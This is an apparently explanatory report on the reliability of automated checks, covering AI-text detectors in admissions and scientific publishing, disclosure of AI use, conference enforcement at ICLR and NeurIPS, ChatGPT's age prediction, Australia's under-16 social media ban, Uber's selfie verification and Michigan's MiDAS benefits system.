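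GPTZero had labelled as AI 67.8% of the essays that the officers thought were more likely AI than human. Half the essays in the set were AI, so an officer's suspicion raised the odds that an essay was AI from even to about 2.1 to 1. In a set where one essay in 20 is AI-written, the same suspicion would be right only about one time in ten. One of the five officers gave nearly every essay the same rating. The study compared the officers' ratings with GPTZero's labels rather than known authorship, so some of the officers' apparent mistakes may have been GPTZero's.

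The officers gave lower marks for quality to essays they suspected of AI use. This held after Isley and colleagues adjusted for an automated measure of quality and for GPTZero's label, and the label made no detectable difference to the marks in that analysis. With only five officers, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that an applicant who writes every word herself and happens to sound like a chatbot gets lower marks even in a programme with no detector. Nobody tells her about the suspicion, so she can't answer it. A programme without a classifier can still have false positives if its readers privately guess who used AI.

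The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

### Correct flags that don't prove a breach

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) publishes ten journals whose archive allows the same comparison on a larger scale. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on abstracts, methods sections and reviewers' comments from 2021 to 2024.

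| Text | Wrongly flagged, January 2021 to September 2022 | Flagged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 40 of 18,467 (0.22%) | 2,749 of 11,959 (23%) |
| Methods sections | 13 of 18,303 (0.07%) | 1,209 of 11,875 (10%) |
| Reviewers' comments | 4 of 12,908 (0.03%) | 348 of 7,211 (4.8%) |

If the early error rate for abstracts still held in 2024, the detector would have flagged only about 26 of the 11,959 abstracts had humans written them all unaided. It flagged 2,749. At that rate, about 99% of the flags were correct, a higher share than most institutions will get from a classifier.

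The flags were correct about the presence of AI text, but the detector couldn't distinguish text that a model had written from text it had translated or edited. If one researcher writes her abstract in Japanese and has a chatbot translate it, and another gives the chatbot his results and has it write the abstract, the detector may well flag both. AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025), which cover meeting abstracts and not journal papers, let authors revise or translate their own text with AI and require them to disclose only new text that AI produced. Under that rule, only the second researcher would have to disclose his use of AI. If four in five of the flagged authors had only translated or polished their own words (an invented figure), a flag that was 99% reliable as evidence of AI text would be at most 20% reliable as evidence of a breach.

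Nobody knows how many authors used AI to translate abstracts they had already written and how many used it to generate new ones. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have AI text in their manuscripts. This fits the idea that many authors wanted help with their English, but both uses save a non-native speaker work.

The flags on reviewers' comments are better evidence of misconduct, although there were far fewer of them. The journals banned generative AI from peer review in late 2023. After that, any reviewer who was correctly flagged had broken the rule, whatever they had used the AI for. If the early error rate still held in 2024, only about two of that year's 348 flags would be false.

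The ban may have had little effect. Flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter after it took effect, then started rising again. That is a drop of 26%, not the more than 50% that Evanko and Di Natale report, and it could easily be due to chance.

Editors also rejected manuscripts with AI text before peer review much more often, wherever the authors worked. These papers may have been worse, or editors may have disliked the prose. As with the admissions essays, archival data can't show which explanation is right.

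### How many authors disclose

Most journals allow AI help with writing as long as authors disclose it, so a paper's declaration about AI use is usually a disclosure statement. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; later published in *PNAS*) covers 5,114 journals, of which 3,556 required disclosure at the start of 2025 and only 27 banned AI outright. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025.

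He and Bu used word frequencies to estimate the amount of AI writing. For example, if an adjective appears in 1 of every 1,000 human abstracts, 11 of every 1,000 AI abstracts and 3 of every 1,000 abstracts from this year, a mixture of 20% AI and 80% human text would explain this year's figure, since 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3. The method considers all adjectives together and picks the mixture that makes the observed frequencies most probable. For early 2025, the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times the share of papers that disclosed it.

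*Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), in the magazine Times Higher Education, reported this as one suspect paper in 40 admitting to AI use, and He and Bu use similar words. But their main method estimates a proportion for a whole group without identifying individual papers, so the ratio compares two totals and can't show whether any particular author failed to disclose AI use. The count of 76 is probably also too low, because it covers only the methods and acknowledgements sections. Many journals ask for the statement in a section before the references, and a few collect it in the cover letter or the submission system, where readers don't see it.

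He and Bu also found that AI writing grew just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one. They present this as a failure in their title, but nearly all the policies allow AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce AI writing. He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the sample.

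A smaller study, *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026), did compare flags and disclosures paper by paper. The researchers ran Originality.ai on 7,251 articles published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. The classifier flagged 195 articles as containing AI text, and six of those had a disclosure. On the face of it, the other 189 articles broke the journal's disclosure policy.

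That reading gives too little weight to false positives. In the months before ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles each month. If its false positive rate was 1% throughout, about 70 of the 195 flags were wrong. Flags from the end of the period are much more believable, because the monthly share had reached 11.3% by March 2025. Because of the base-rate problem, the same detector applied to the same journal produced mostly false flags in 2022 and probably mostly correct ones in 2025.

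Two other studies used no detector and counted what authors declared when submitting manuscripts. BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that 1,431 of the next 25,114 submissions to 49 of its journals (5.7%) declared some AI use. In surveys, between 50% and 76% of researchers report using AI, and AlFayyad and colleagues conclude that authors may be under-reporting. They may well be, but researchers who use AI at work haven't necessarily used it on the paper they are submitting. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found declarations on 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts at 13 JAMA Network journals. The share rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

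Computer scientists disclose far more. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that 64% of ICLR submissions in 2026 contained a statement on AI use.

| What the researchers counted | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Papers published since 2023 (He and Bu) | 0.1% |
| *JAMA Network Open* articles, 2022 to March 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | 0.2% |
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, 2023 to 2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | 2.7% |
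| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | 5.7% |
| Submissions to ICLR 2026 (*Expectations and Practices*) | 64% |

Differences in AI use can't plausibly explain a range this wide. *JAMA Network Open* appears in two of these studies, and its authors declared AI use on 4.1% of submissions but disclosed it in only 0.2% of published articles. Part of that gap arises because the count of published articles starts before ChatGPT and leaves out uses other than writing, and because the journal doesn't publish everything it receives. Even so, disclosure seems to depend heavily on whether authors answer a direct question on a form or have to remember to add a sentence to the acknowledgements.

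The high figure for ICLR has its own problem, because one statement appeared word for word in 95 unrelated submissions. The statement was thorough, and in it the authors took full responsibility for the content, but wording shared by 95 papers is very weak evidence of what any of them did.

### Lies, stigma and unclear rules

The researchers He and Bu wrote of authors' "cautious approach" to disclosing AI use. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that he would describe the failure to disclose "as a lie", and he compared it to hiding a conflict of interest.

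That fairly describes most of the flagged admissions essays. Some applicants may have signed the statement without reading it, but the rule was not vague.

The description fits scientific papers less well, because leaving AI out of the acknowledgements isn't quite the same as signing a false statement. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) applied the same before-and-after design to texts from the British and Swedish parliaments and found a steep rise in AI writing that the writers consistently failed to disclose. Disclosure was strongly recommended, but ignoring a recommendation doesn't amount to a false declaration.

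Many authors also can't tell whether they have to disclose their AI use. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) describes an emerging standard under which authors must disclose AI-generated text but not AI copy-editing, though some publishers require disclosure of any use. An author who resubmits a rejected paper to another journal may therefore have to disclose AI use that the first journal exempted. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) adds that requirements vary so much that proper disclosure can take hours of extra work, with no benefit to the author.

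There are signs of this confusion in the declarations. At the BMJ Group journals, 87% of authors who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing, which is roughly the use that many other publishers exempt from disclosure. Perhaps most AI use is polishing, or perhaps authors who polished their text disclosed it and those who generated whole sections did not. Glynn wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because it has no clear limit.

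Stigma could also explain why some authors don't disclose their AI use. An author who knows that she must disclose it but doesn't, because she fears that reviewers will think less of her, is still breaking the rule, but her motive suggests a remedy other than punishment. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* reports a 2025 survey by the publisher Springer Nature in which researchers said that around half of their AI use went undisclosed. The figure was over three-quarters among doctoral students and others early in their careers. Stigma could account for the difference, since junior researchers have the most to lose from a sceptical reviewer, but so could confusion, since they also have the least experience of journals' rules.

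Whether disclosing AI use harms a paper is still unclear. The admissions officers marked down essays they suspected of AI use, but those applicants had broken a ban, and nobody had disclosed anything. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) notes that its authors know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. Fear of harming their paper can keep authors from disclosing AI use, even if that fear is unfounded.

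These explanations lead to different policies. If authors are mostly confused, a journal should ask one specific question on the submission form. If they are afraid, it could hide the answer from reviewers until the reviewers have submitted their scores. If they are lying, it needs a way to detect false answers.

### The cases nobody can count

Old submissions can't be used to measure how much AI writing a detector misses. Isley and colleagues cite controlled tests for that, but those tests use text written entirely by AI and don't cover an applicant who rewrites a chatbot's draft by hand.

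Articles that disclose AI use are an imperfect test of a detector. Originality.ai flagged six of the 15 articles in *JAMA Network Open* that disclosed AI use. The other nine may have contained too little AI text to reach the detector's 10% minimum, and people who disclose AI use are unlikely to resemble people who hide it. At ICML 2026, organisers planted hidden markers in papers to catch reviewers using AI, a method that doesn't depend on writing style.

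When it is unclear how much AI use a detector misses, it can also be unclear whether AI use is rising or falling. Counting both "mixed" and fully AI-written admissions essays, the share flagged by GPTZero at high confidence rose from 38.0% in 2024 to 44.9% in 2025, while the share flagged by Pangram fell from 40.7% to 34.5%. Both detectors flagged a larger share of essays as fully AI-written in 2025, so that increase is better supported.

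What these studies can establish about an individual depends on the rule on AI use. The master's programme allowed applicants no AI in 2025, and a strict GPTZero flag was correct at least 98% of the time, so a flag was strong evidence that an applicant had broken the rule. But that figure is an average, and the archive offers no way to recognise an honest applicant whose ordinary style triggers the detector. Even if a flag on a cancer abstract were certain to be correct, it would not show whether the author had done anything wrong.

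### Two conferences, two uses of a flag

ICLR's policy in 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for whatever the model produced. After complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would use detectors to pick out papers for a closer look. It would act on a flag only if an area chair, the senior academic who oversees a group of papers, found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references.

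ICLR (2026) later reported that the conference had received more than 75,000 reviews, too many for people to screen by hand, so the organisers ran two detectors on all of them. When both detectors classified a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers emailed the area chair, who weighed this along with other signs of a poor review, such as extreme brevity. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low-quality reviews would lose their place in the reviewer pool. A reviewer who had used AI to tidy up a sound assessment was unlikely to be penalised.

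The organisers sent area chairs the papers with a high proportion of AI text. They also ran a program that looked up every reference in bibliographic databases and on the web. That program made a lot of mistakes too, such as flagging references whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs looked at each flagged reference, and the programme chairs then checked them all again by hand, so at least three people reviewed every flagged paper. ICLR rejected the papers found to have invented references and let their authors appeal.

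The procedure works because anyone can look up a reference, and an author accused of inventing a paper can produce it. Its drawback is that ICLR mostly enforced something other than its disclosure rule. An author who had a model write the whole submission and didn't disclose it, but checked the references carefully, would probably not have been caught. ICLR doesn't report how many flags its area chairs dismissed, so the share of correct flags is unknown.

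NeurIPS's 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, required authors to attest that they had used AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) then scored each of the 969 submissions by the share of its passages that Pangram classified as AI-generated. It rejected 178 submissions, ordinarily with no appeal, and required proof of compliance, such as a version history from before and after the AI edits, for another 123.

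The organisers first tested the detector, Pangram, on 159 papers from a comparable conference in 2022, and none scored 50% or more. It also flagged none of the ten human-written passages that they had a model proofread or lightly copy-edit, but with so few passages, the true rate of false flags on permitted editing could be as high as a quarter. The results depended heavily on passage length. When the organisers split the submissions into passages of 250 to 350 words, Pangram gave 42.7% of them a score of at least 90%. With passages of about 100 words, which the organisers adopted to be cautious, the figure was 12.7%.

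NeurIPS also varied the threshold according to the declaration. Most of the rejected papers had scores of at least 80% or 90%, but 22 were rejected at 50% or more because their authors had declared that they used no AI, or had declared nothing. The rule has some logic, since a high score contradicts a denial more than it contradicts an admission, and it rewards people for disclosing. But an author who truthfully declared no AI use could have her paper rejected at a score that would have been safe for someone who admitted using AI.

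## Age and identity checks in operation

Researchers could measure text detectors' mistakes in the field because universities and journals had kept writing from before ChatGPT. Age checks have no such archive, and usually only the company that runs the check sees the flags. Even the company doesn't know most users' true ages. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from regulators, surveys and people who complain.

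### ChatGPT's unpublished error rate

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. The system defaults to the teen version when it can't determine a user's age. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, this can put adults in the teen version if they have new accounts, chat late at night or ask about things that interest teenagers.

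These adults can appeal to Persona, the outside verification company, with a selfie or an ID. A young-looking 19-year-old may fail the selfie check and then need the ID as well.

Some adults may not be able to confirm their age. At launch, OpenAI promised that wrongly flagged users would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age". According to its current help page, that promise still holds for accounts that were moved from the adult version to the teen one. Other users must check whether verification is available to them, and for a time the mobile app showed the verification button even to people who couldn't use it.

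Neither the launch statement nor the help page gives an error rate. The help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect". To judge the system, an outsider would need at least the share of adults it flags and the share of minors it misses. Small differences in the first number affect many people, since flagging 1% of adults would put a million of them in the teen version for every 100 million adult accounts.

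OpenAI could publish the number of people who verify their age after being flagged as minors, but that would be a poor measure of how many adults are wrongly flagged. It would leave out adults who ignore the prompt to verify, and it would include 17-year-olds who look old enough to pass the selfie check.

The complaints that TechRadar collected show that false positives happen, including to long-time subscribers to the most expensive plan, but not how often. Many of the users objected less to the restrictions than to what they had to do to lift them. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one of them wrote on Reddit. TechRadar adds that YouTube and Instagram have drawn similar complaints from adults.

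### What Australia asked platforms to do

Australia has produced much better evidence, because its online safety regulator, eSafety, can demand information from the companies and has surveyed children. Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety applies the rule to ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty.

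The regulator recommends a "waterfall" of checks. A platform asks for a date of birth but can't rely on it alone, so it also looks for signs that the user is younger than declared, such as account activity or a report from a parent. If it finds any, it asks for proof, such as a face check. If it still has doubts, it should move to something stronger, such as a bank record or an ID. The Department of Infrastructure's *social media minimum age and age assurance trial fact sheet* explains that platforms must offer reasonable alternatives to government ID and destroy the information they collect for the check once they have used it.

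The best-known figure is the roughly 4.7 million accounts that platforms had removed or restricted by mid-December 2025. eSafety's first compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), adds more than 300,000 by early March. These figures come from the platforms and count accounts rather than children, so a child with five accounts, some of them long abandoned, could be counted five times.

The 4.7 million figure is also weak evidence about classifiers. Amanda Third, a researcher taking part in the regulator's study of the ban, told Reuters that everyone had expected platforms to start with users who had declared themselves under 16, and to start guessing other users' ages only by the middle of 2026. Platforms can find the self-declared users by searching their own records, without a classifier.

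### Inviting children to take the test

At least one platform wrote to users who had already declared that they were under 16 and invited them to take an age check if that age was wrong. The company told eSafety it wanted to avoid locking out people who had entered the wrong birthday. eSafety thought it obvious that many children would try the check. eSafety gives the example of Jackie, a 14-year-old whose declared age was correct. She follows the link the day before the ban, the face check estimates that she is 16, and she keeps her account.

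The mistake here comes from the base rate as much as from the face check. People rarely understate their age on a social media form, so nearly everyone who has declared an age of 14 or 15 is a child. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 such users take the check, and 20 of them are 16 or over and mistyped their age. If the check passes 80% of those 20 and 30% of the children, it restores 16 accounts correctly and 294 wrongly. About 95% of the people who pass are under 16. A platform that asked this group for a document instead would inconvenience the 20 who mistyped their age.

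Some platforms also let users repeat the face check more than ten times, although the companies that supply the technology generally recommend no more than five attempts. Even if the chance of passing each check is small, the chance of passing at least once grows with every try. Other platforms offered the same check again after a new warning that a user might be underage. In another of eSafety's examples, a father reports that his 15-year-old has an account, the platform asks for a second age check, and the teenager chooses the face scan that worked the first time.

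Parents who tried to report a child's account could be asked for more proof than the child was. In one example, a mother gave the platform her 14-year-old's name, username and date of birth, and it asked for a lawyer's letter to prove that she was the parent. Some platforms demanded less proof from a supposed parent vouching that a child was over 16 than from one reporting a child. On others, moderators searched a reported account for signs that the user was a child and left it alone if they found none, although they could have asked for an age check.

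### Before and after

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is the most useful study of the rule so far because it asked the same children twice. The sample was 803 children aged 10 to 15, first surveyed in November and December 2025 and then again in March and April 2026. To count as holding an account, a child had to have their own account on a platform and to have used that platform in the past four weeks.

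| Share of children who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| held an account on any restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| held one on YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| held one on Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| held one on TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| held one on Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| held one on Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| used any restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

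The changes for Instagram and Facebook were too small to be statistically significant. About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the ban still had one afterwards. The share using social media at least daily was around three in five both before and after the ban, partly because many platforms, especially YouTube, can be used without an account.

The survey has no comparison group. Children tend to open accounts as they get older, so the share might have risen a little without the ban, and the rule may have reduced it by slightly more than ten points. On the other hand, the answers depend on children admitting to an account they aren't supposed to have.

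An earlier survey of 898 parents found a bigger fall, from 49.7% to 31.3% of children aged 8 to 15. The two surveys covered different age ranges, but parents may also have underestimated their children's social media use. In the survey of children, the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

Later studies also found modest effects. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a survey of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, published in *JAMA Pediatrics*. By July 2026, 57 of them had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Only 60 had received an age-check request from any platform. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that 85% of a group aged 12 to 17 still used restricted platforms,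 but this figure is hard to interpret because the rule doesn't cover the oldest of them.

### Wrong answers and missing checks

Many of the children were never checked by an age classifier, so these results don't show that classifiers are useless. eSafety asked the 357 children who still held accounts why they had been able to keep them, and each child could give more than one reason.

| Reason for keeping an account | Share | What went wrong |
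|---|---|---|
| The platform hadn't asked for proof of age | 50.2% | no visible check |
| The account gave an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | the platform accepted a false declaration |
| The age check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% | classifier error |
| The child used make-up, someone else's ID or a similar trick | 12.0% | evasion |
| A parent helped | 10.9% | evasion |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | weak check at sign-up |
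| The child used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% | evasion |

Better classifiers alone would have left most of these children's accounts open. A face check that never misjudged anyone would have helped with at most 18% of the children, or about 30% if it had also stopped everyone who used make-up or a borrowed ID.

A child can tell whether a platform asked for a selfie, but not whether a model running in the background classified the account as an adult's. "Never asked" in the first row can therefore mean that no check took place or that an invisible check failed. The compliance report helps to separate the two. Some platforms weren't running any age inference for the purposes of the rule, even though they already had models that could do it. Others were still building their models, and some had models that took months to flag an account with confidence. Most platforms didn't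 ask for outside proof at or near sign-up.

Sometimes a platform did not need to estimate a user's age because the account already gave it. One parent told eSafety that her daughter's accounts had stayed active even though they showed her real date of birth.

### Fifty accounts

*Australia's teen social media ban fails to clear first hurdle* (Kaye, 2026) describes a test by KJR, the firm that ran the government's 2025 trial of age-check technology. KJR's testers opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms, declaring an age of 16 on each. None of the nine ever asked for proof, and all 50 accounts were still active in July 2026. Some received advertisements for youth bank accounts, which suggests that the platforms had registered the age range. The tenth platform, the live-streaming service Kick, wouldn't open an account without proof of age.

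Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, objected that the accounts gave a permitted age and may not have behaved as a real child's would. That is a fair criticism of the test as evidence about age inference, because a model that looks for childish behaviour can't find any in an account that an adult tester hardly uses. But the objection implies that a 13-year-old who enters a false birth year gets an account immediately and keeps it until something reveals her age. The test also used only five or six accounts on each platform, so it can't rule out that one of the platforms checks a fair number of new users.

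The 2025 trial had left this problem out. Colm Gannon, who advised it on behalf of a charity for missing and exploited children, told Kaye that advisers had wanted to discuss how children would get round the checks, including by giving false birth dates, and had "kept on being told" that this wasn't part of the trial. A good result for the face software was therefore weak evidence of how the whole system would work.

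### Guessing from posts or asking at the door

Meta and Kick check ages in quite different ways. Meta uses AI to scan posts, bios and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades, so most adults never encounter the check. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Meta had removed access to more than 750,000 Australian accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s. The figure doesn't show how many of those judgments were correct. Some may have been wrong because a caption about a girl's 14th birthday, for example, could have been written by her aunt.

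Kick told Reuters that it was too new to have enough data to estimate users' ages, so it asks everyone who joins for proof of age, including adults no model would have flagged. Some other platforms went nearly as far, logging out all their Australian users until they passed a third-party age check.

Meta would prefer a single age signal from the phone's operating system or the app store. A device that already stores its owner's age could share only the age range, and credentials that prove age without revealing identity would protect privacy further. eSafety noted in March that Apple already offered such a signal but that some platforms hadn't signed up for it. It didn't name the platforms, but said some had spent years calling for app stores to do more.

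### Enforcement and the courts

The law penalises a platform for failing to take reasonable steps, so eSafety has to show that the company's systems were inadequate, and finding a child with an account doesn't prove that. By March 2026 eSafety had sent 23 compulsory requests for information and opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of the investigations by the middle of the year, but in late May the commissioner told the Senate that she had made no final decision. In July eSafety saw some improvement but was still concerned about all five platforms.

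The government responded in June by deciding to double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and give the regulator stronger powers to demand information (Albanese and Wells, *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

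On 20 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that eSafety was using its new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over the five services. Stanciuc reports that eSafety hadn't filed the case yet. Two weeks later the High Court, Australia's highest, began hearing two challenges to the law. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, argues that the ban infringes the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit also objects on privacy grounds, and says it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms. Neither challenge depends on how accurate the age checks are.

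### The case for a leaky check

Regulators can accept most of this evidence and still defend the rule by arguing that no single check has to be reliable if the next one catches what it missed. A child can gain access with a false birth date, but behaviour that doesn't match the declared age triggers a face scan, and a doubtful scan leads to a request for a document. eSafety told Reuters that this approach has "no single point of failure" if platforms implement it correctly. The evidence so far is that they haven't, so the layered system remains largely untested.

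A check that some children get past may also change what children regard as normal. In the survey of 803 children, the share who agreed that most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. About two-thirds of parents supported the restrictions before and after, and teachers reported that some pupils seemed relieved. Wells says the law protects an Australian child's right "to be free from harm".

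Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4% said the restrictions had no impact on them. Most of them still used the platforms, so these results are roughly what one would expect and are weak evidence about what a well-enforced ban would do.

Critics object to both the aim and the method. Noah Jones, a Sydney teenager who was originally a plaintiff in the constitutional challenge, calls the law a step towards censorship. His mother fears that young people won't learn to recognise dangers online. In *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026), the Institute of Public Affairs, a think tank that opposes the ban, accuses the government of "regulatory fishing expeditions" against companies. The survey gives some support to the worry that children will keep using social media out of sight, since fewer parents now know what their children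 are doing. However, some parents may simply have assumed that the ban had worked.

eSafety received some submissions about people over 16 being locked out of their accounts, and concluded that this didn't appear to be a widespread problem on any platform. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people who lose an account by mistake are more likely to complain to the platform than to a regulator. Platforms also wrongly flag few people when they rarely check anyone, so the number of false positives will probably rise if eSafety gets the stricter checks it wants.

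### Data collected to correct a mistake

An adult whom a model wrongly flags as a minor usually has to hand over more personal data to prove their age. Someone who used ChatGPT without giving OpenAI a photograph may have to send a passport and a live selfie to Persona, a company they have never heard of. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. Users can cover the ID number before they upload the document. These measures limit the damage from a breach, but users cannot check that the deletion happens.

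In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker had broken into a customer support system used by an outside contractor, and that the stored government ID photos of about 70,000 users might have been exposed. Many of those users had sent in their IDs to appeal a decision about their age. Users whose age the platform had not questioned had no reason to do so, so this part of the breach affected people who had already been flagged, including some adults flagged by mistake.

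The higher a model's false positive rate, the more identity documents a company or its contractors collect. If a service with 50 million adult users wrongly flags 2% of them as minors and half of those send an ID, its contractor will handle 500,000 documents that a perfect classifier would have made unnecessary. Asking everyone for an ID at sign-up would produce far more. Users who refuse to send an ID, as some ChatGPT users have said they will, keep their privacy but lose access to the adult version.

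Waiting also affects some people more than others. An adult placed in ChatGPT's teen version can still use it to learn and write while she decides whether to send a selfie. Someone who has to pass a face check to work can lose their income the same day if the check wrongly flags them.

### The courier whose selfies didn't match

Uber Eats, the food delivery service, asks couriers for selfies to check their claim to be the registered account holder, since some couriers let others use their accounts. Software compares each selfie with a photograph on file.

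Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, began working for Uber Eats in November 2019. In 2021 the company removed him from the app and told him his selfies had repeatedly failed to match. He took Uber to an employment tribunal, alleging race discrimination. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union funded his case. Uber tried and failed to have the claim thrown out early. In March 2024, before the final hearing, it settled for an undisclosed sum, by which time Manjang had his access back.

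He received compensation in the settlement, and the failed attempt to end the case early meant that his claim was at least arguable. The case didn't establish that the software was worse at recognising Black faces, because the tribunal never heard the full evidence. Uber didn't admit that it was, and said that its checks included human review and that automated face verification wasn't why he had temporarily lost his account.

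To settle that question, someone would have had to compare how often the software rejected genuine couriers of different races, using Uber's own photographs and threshold. One man's rejections, however many, can't provide that comparison. In NIST's tests, face-matching error rates differed between demographic groups, which makes his allegation plausible, but the size of the gap depended on the algorithm.

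Frequent checks make even a low error rate serious for a courier. If the software wrongly rejects one in 1,000 genuine selfies, a courier who takes two a day for 250 working days has about a 39% chance of at least one false rejection that year, assuming independent errors. The errors won't be independent for a courier whose face the software handles badly, and a reviewer may take several mismatches in a row as proof that someone else is using the account.

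The Commission was also concerned that, after the mismatches, nobody had told Manjang how the process that led to his removal worked or given him an effective way to challenge it. A courier in that position can't fix the problem by taking another selfie, because the company doesn't believe his selfies, so he needs a person to look at his face and his ID.

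## Official inquiries into automated checks on benefit claims and compliance forms

Uber settled with its courier before a tribunal could examine the selfie check in detail. Governments that run automated checks on benefit claims have had to reveal much more, because courts, auditors and parliamentary inquiries can demand their records. Those records include details that an error rate leaves out, such as who had to prove what after a mismatch. They also show that only two of five well-known systems used a learned classifier, although AI models are commonly blamed for the scandals.

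| System | Kind of check | What it measured in place of the declared fact |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | record matching, then fixed rules | average weekly wage over a quarter, or the employer's account |
| Risk-classification model, Netherlands | learned classifier | resemblance to earlier incorrect applications |
| Robodebt, Australia | record matching, then a fixed rule | average fortnightly income over a year |
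| Child benefit checks, UK | record matching | a trip abroad with no recorded return |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | learned classifier | resemblance to applications that staff had thought worth investigating |

### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The state was short of money after the recession, and its auditor had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). Around the same time, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud claims, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

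In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that the software at issue was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor coded.

MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants declared and what employers reported. Some of these discrepancies arose from how the agency averaged earnings. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015, lost his job at the start of February and claimed benefits. The agency divided his earnings by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had made $723.62 each week, including those when he was out of work. Undark found this calculation in a lawsuit, which alleges that the agency used the same method against other claimants.

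Other discrepancies arose when two people gave different accounts of the same event. Carmelita Colvin, who worked for a cleaning company, said her employer had suspended her and never called her back. The employer reported that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible. According to Colvin's lawyer, the system automatically treated employers' accounts as correct. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

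After finding a discrepancy, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages, or 14 if they used the post. If no answer arrived in time, the rules required a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. The District Court noted that MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent.

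The agency's previous questionnaire included a warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. The new one did not, and it often appeared in an online account that people had no reason to open once their benefits ended. Because MiDAS also searched records going back six years, many recipients had moved.

MiDAS usually made its fraud findings at night, then billed the claimant for the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Anyone who didn't appeal within 30 days faced interest, the seizure of tax refunds and finally deductions from wages. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned he had been accused of fraud when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He told Undark that he had called the agency "probably hundreds of times". The state auditor found that, in one month of 2014, the agency failed to answer about 90% of the more than 260,000 calls made during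 business hours.

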